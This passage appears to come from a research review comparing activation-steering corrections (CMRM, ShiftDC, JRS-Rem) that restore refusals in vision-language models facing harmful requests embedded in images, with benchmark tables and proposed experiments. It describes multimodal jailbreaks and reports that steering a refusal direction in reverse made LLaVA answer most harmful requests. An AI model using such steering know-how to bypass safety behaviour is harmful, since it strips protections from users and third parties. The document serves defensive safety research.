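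The same algebra applies to JRS-Rem. Each correction moves the state to the position it would have along the direction from refusal to compliance if the model saw only the typed text. If that text is openly harmful, the model usually refuses it without the image, so it makes sense that the correction brings back refusals.

It's less clear why JRS-Rem works on image-borne requests, because the typed text is then something harmless like "Demonstrate how to perform this activity". Perhaps the model tends to decline such a request when there is no image, since it can't tell what "this activity" is. The correction would then copy a refusal that has nothing to do with harm. Or the harm may be represented elsewhere in the hidden state and cause a refusal once the correction removes the pressure to comply. Applying JRS-Rem to harmless pictures with the same typed words would help distinguish these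 explanations, because only the first predicts that the model would refuse those too.

### Safety gains and the cost to ordinary use

Wei and colleagues compared the three corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave the model each harmful request as text, with an image combining a generated picture and the harmful keywords. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the scores on three tests of ordinary ability with images, where higher is better.

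| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem did best by a wide margin with almost no downside, but Wei and colleagues designed it and calculated its direction from other HADES examples. The gap was narrower on another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, where CMRM cut the rate of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench from 73.1% to 12.3%, ShiftDC to 16.6% and JRS-Rem to 5.1%.

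The other two methods look much better in their own papers. CMRM reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%, close to the rate without images, while the model's ScienceQA score fell only from 68.0 to 66.1. Zou and colleagues report that ShiftDC left LLaVA's scores on MME and MM-Vet essentially unchanged, but the MME score fell by about 10% in the later comparison.

The images probably explain some of the difference. On VLSafe, a blank image weakens the model's safety almost as much as the original pictures do, so CMRM can remove most of the problem by subtracting the blank image's effect. The HADES images match the requests, which moves the hidden state further towards compliance, and a correction calculated from a blank image doesn't account for that extra shift.

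ShiftDC reduced harmful answers more when the harm was written in the image than when it was depicted. In Zou and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, the rate of harmful answers fell from 45.4% to 38.0% for requests with only a generated picture. For rendered text, it fell from 69.3% to 39.7% on MM-SafetyBench and from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep. The remaining rates on MM-SafetyBench are high partly because the benchmark includes five topics that models rarely refuse even as typed text. For rendered requests about illegal activity, the rate fell from 70.3% to 6.4%.

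JRS-Rem also reduced harmful answers to image-borne requests, although its direction came from typed harmful requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 67.2% to 19.1% on MM-SafetyBench and from 67.0% to 35.3% on HADES. It fell to between 3.6% and 12.9% in the other two models. The images again contained the harmful words, so these results don't cover harm that is only depicted.

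The tests of ordinary ability aren't designed to reveal excessive caution. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC increased the share of harmless prompts that models labelled unsafe by at most 1.6 percentage points. But those prompts came from general benchmarks, so the result may not hold for pictures that merely look dangerous, such as a locksmith at work. Newer models also give fewer harmful answers before any correction, which leaves less room for improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to only 14.9% of the HADES requests, and JRS-Rem lowered that to 2.8%.

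### Why a successful repair fits both accounts

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem start from opposite diagnoses, but they perform nearly the same operation and both work. The most likely reason is that their directions largely overlap.

Zou and colleagues' safe and unsafe texts also differ in whether the model refuses them, and Wei and colleagues' two groups differ this way by definition. Both teams read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal in text-only models. If VLMs are similar, both corrections mostly push the model back towards refusing, which would produce more refusals whether or not the model had recognized any harm. At the best layer, steering along the refusal direction made Llama-3 refuse 100% of harmless requests.

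Wei and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They pushed the hidden states of refused harmful requests along their direction, and LLaVA-1.5-7B then gave harmful answers to between 67.7% and 80.1% of them. This is good evidence that the direction controls behaviour, but it doesn't show what the direction represents, because a push that made the requests look safe to the model would have the same result.

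To be usable, a correction must make the model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The success of these methods doesn't show that the model already knows which requests are harmful, because that information can come from elsewhere. In ShiftDC, it comes from the caption, and in the main tests of JRS-Rem, it's available in the typed request. The repairs by Xu and colleagues, who added caption states to image states and later trained a model to align the two, are ambiguous in the same way because they also rely on text that describes the image.

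One of Zou and colleagues' results does bear on recognition. They had each VLM classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The models were less accurate with images than with text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy to about the text level. This suggests that ShiftDC changed the models' verdicts as well as their willingness to help, which fits the perception-failure account better. However, ShiftDC copies the caption's position along the safety direction, so it may have improved the verdicts by adding information from the caption rather than by uncovering a judgment the model had already made from the image.

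The same test would be more informative with JRS-Rem. If the recognition account is right, models should classify image-borne requests correctly before the correction, and JRS-Rem should increase refusals without changing those classifications. If the perception-failure account is right, the classifications should start out wrong and become more accurate as refusals increase.

Researchers could also use the harm and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues separated. For image-borne requests that a VLM fulfils, they would measure the harm signal at the last word of the typed request, then steer along each direction in turn. Under the recognition account, the harm signal should already be strong, so strengthening it should change little, while steering towards refusal should restore refusals. Under the perception-failure account, the harm signal should be weak, and strengthening it should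 be enough to make the model refuse. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because the harm direction was much less effective than the refusal direction at causing refusals in Llama-2 and Qwen2, even with text alone. It would be best to start with a VLM that reliably refuses text requests when steered along the harm direction.
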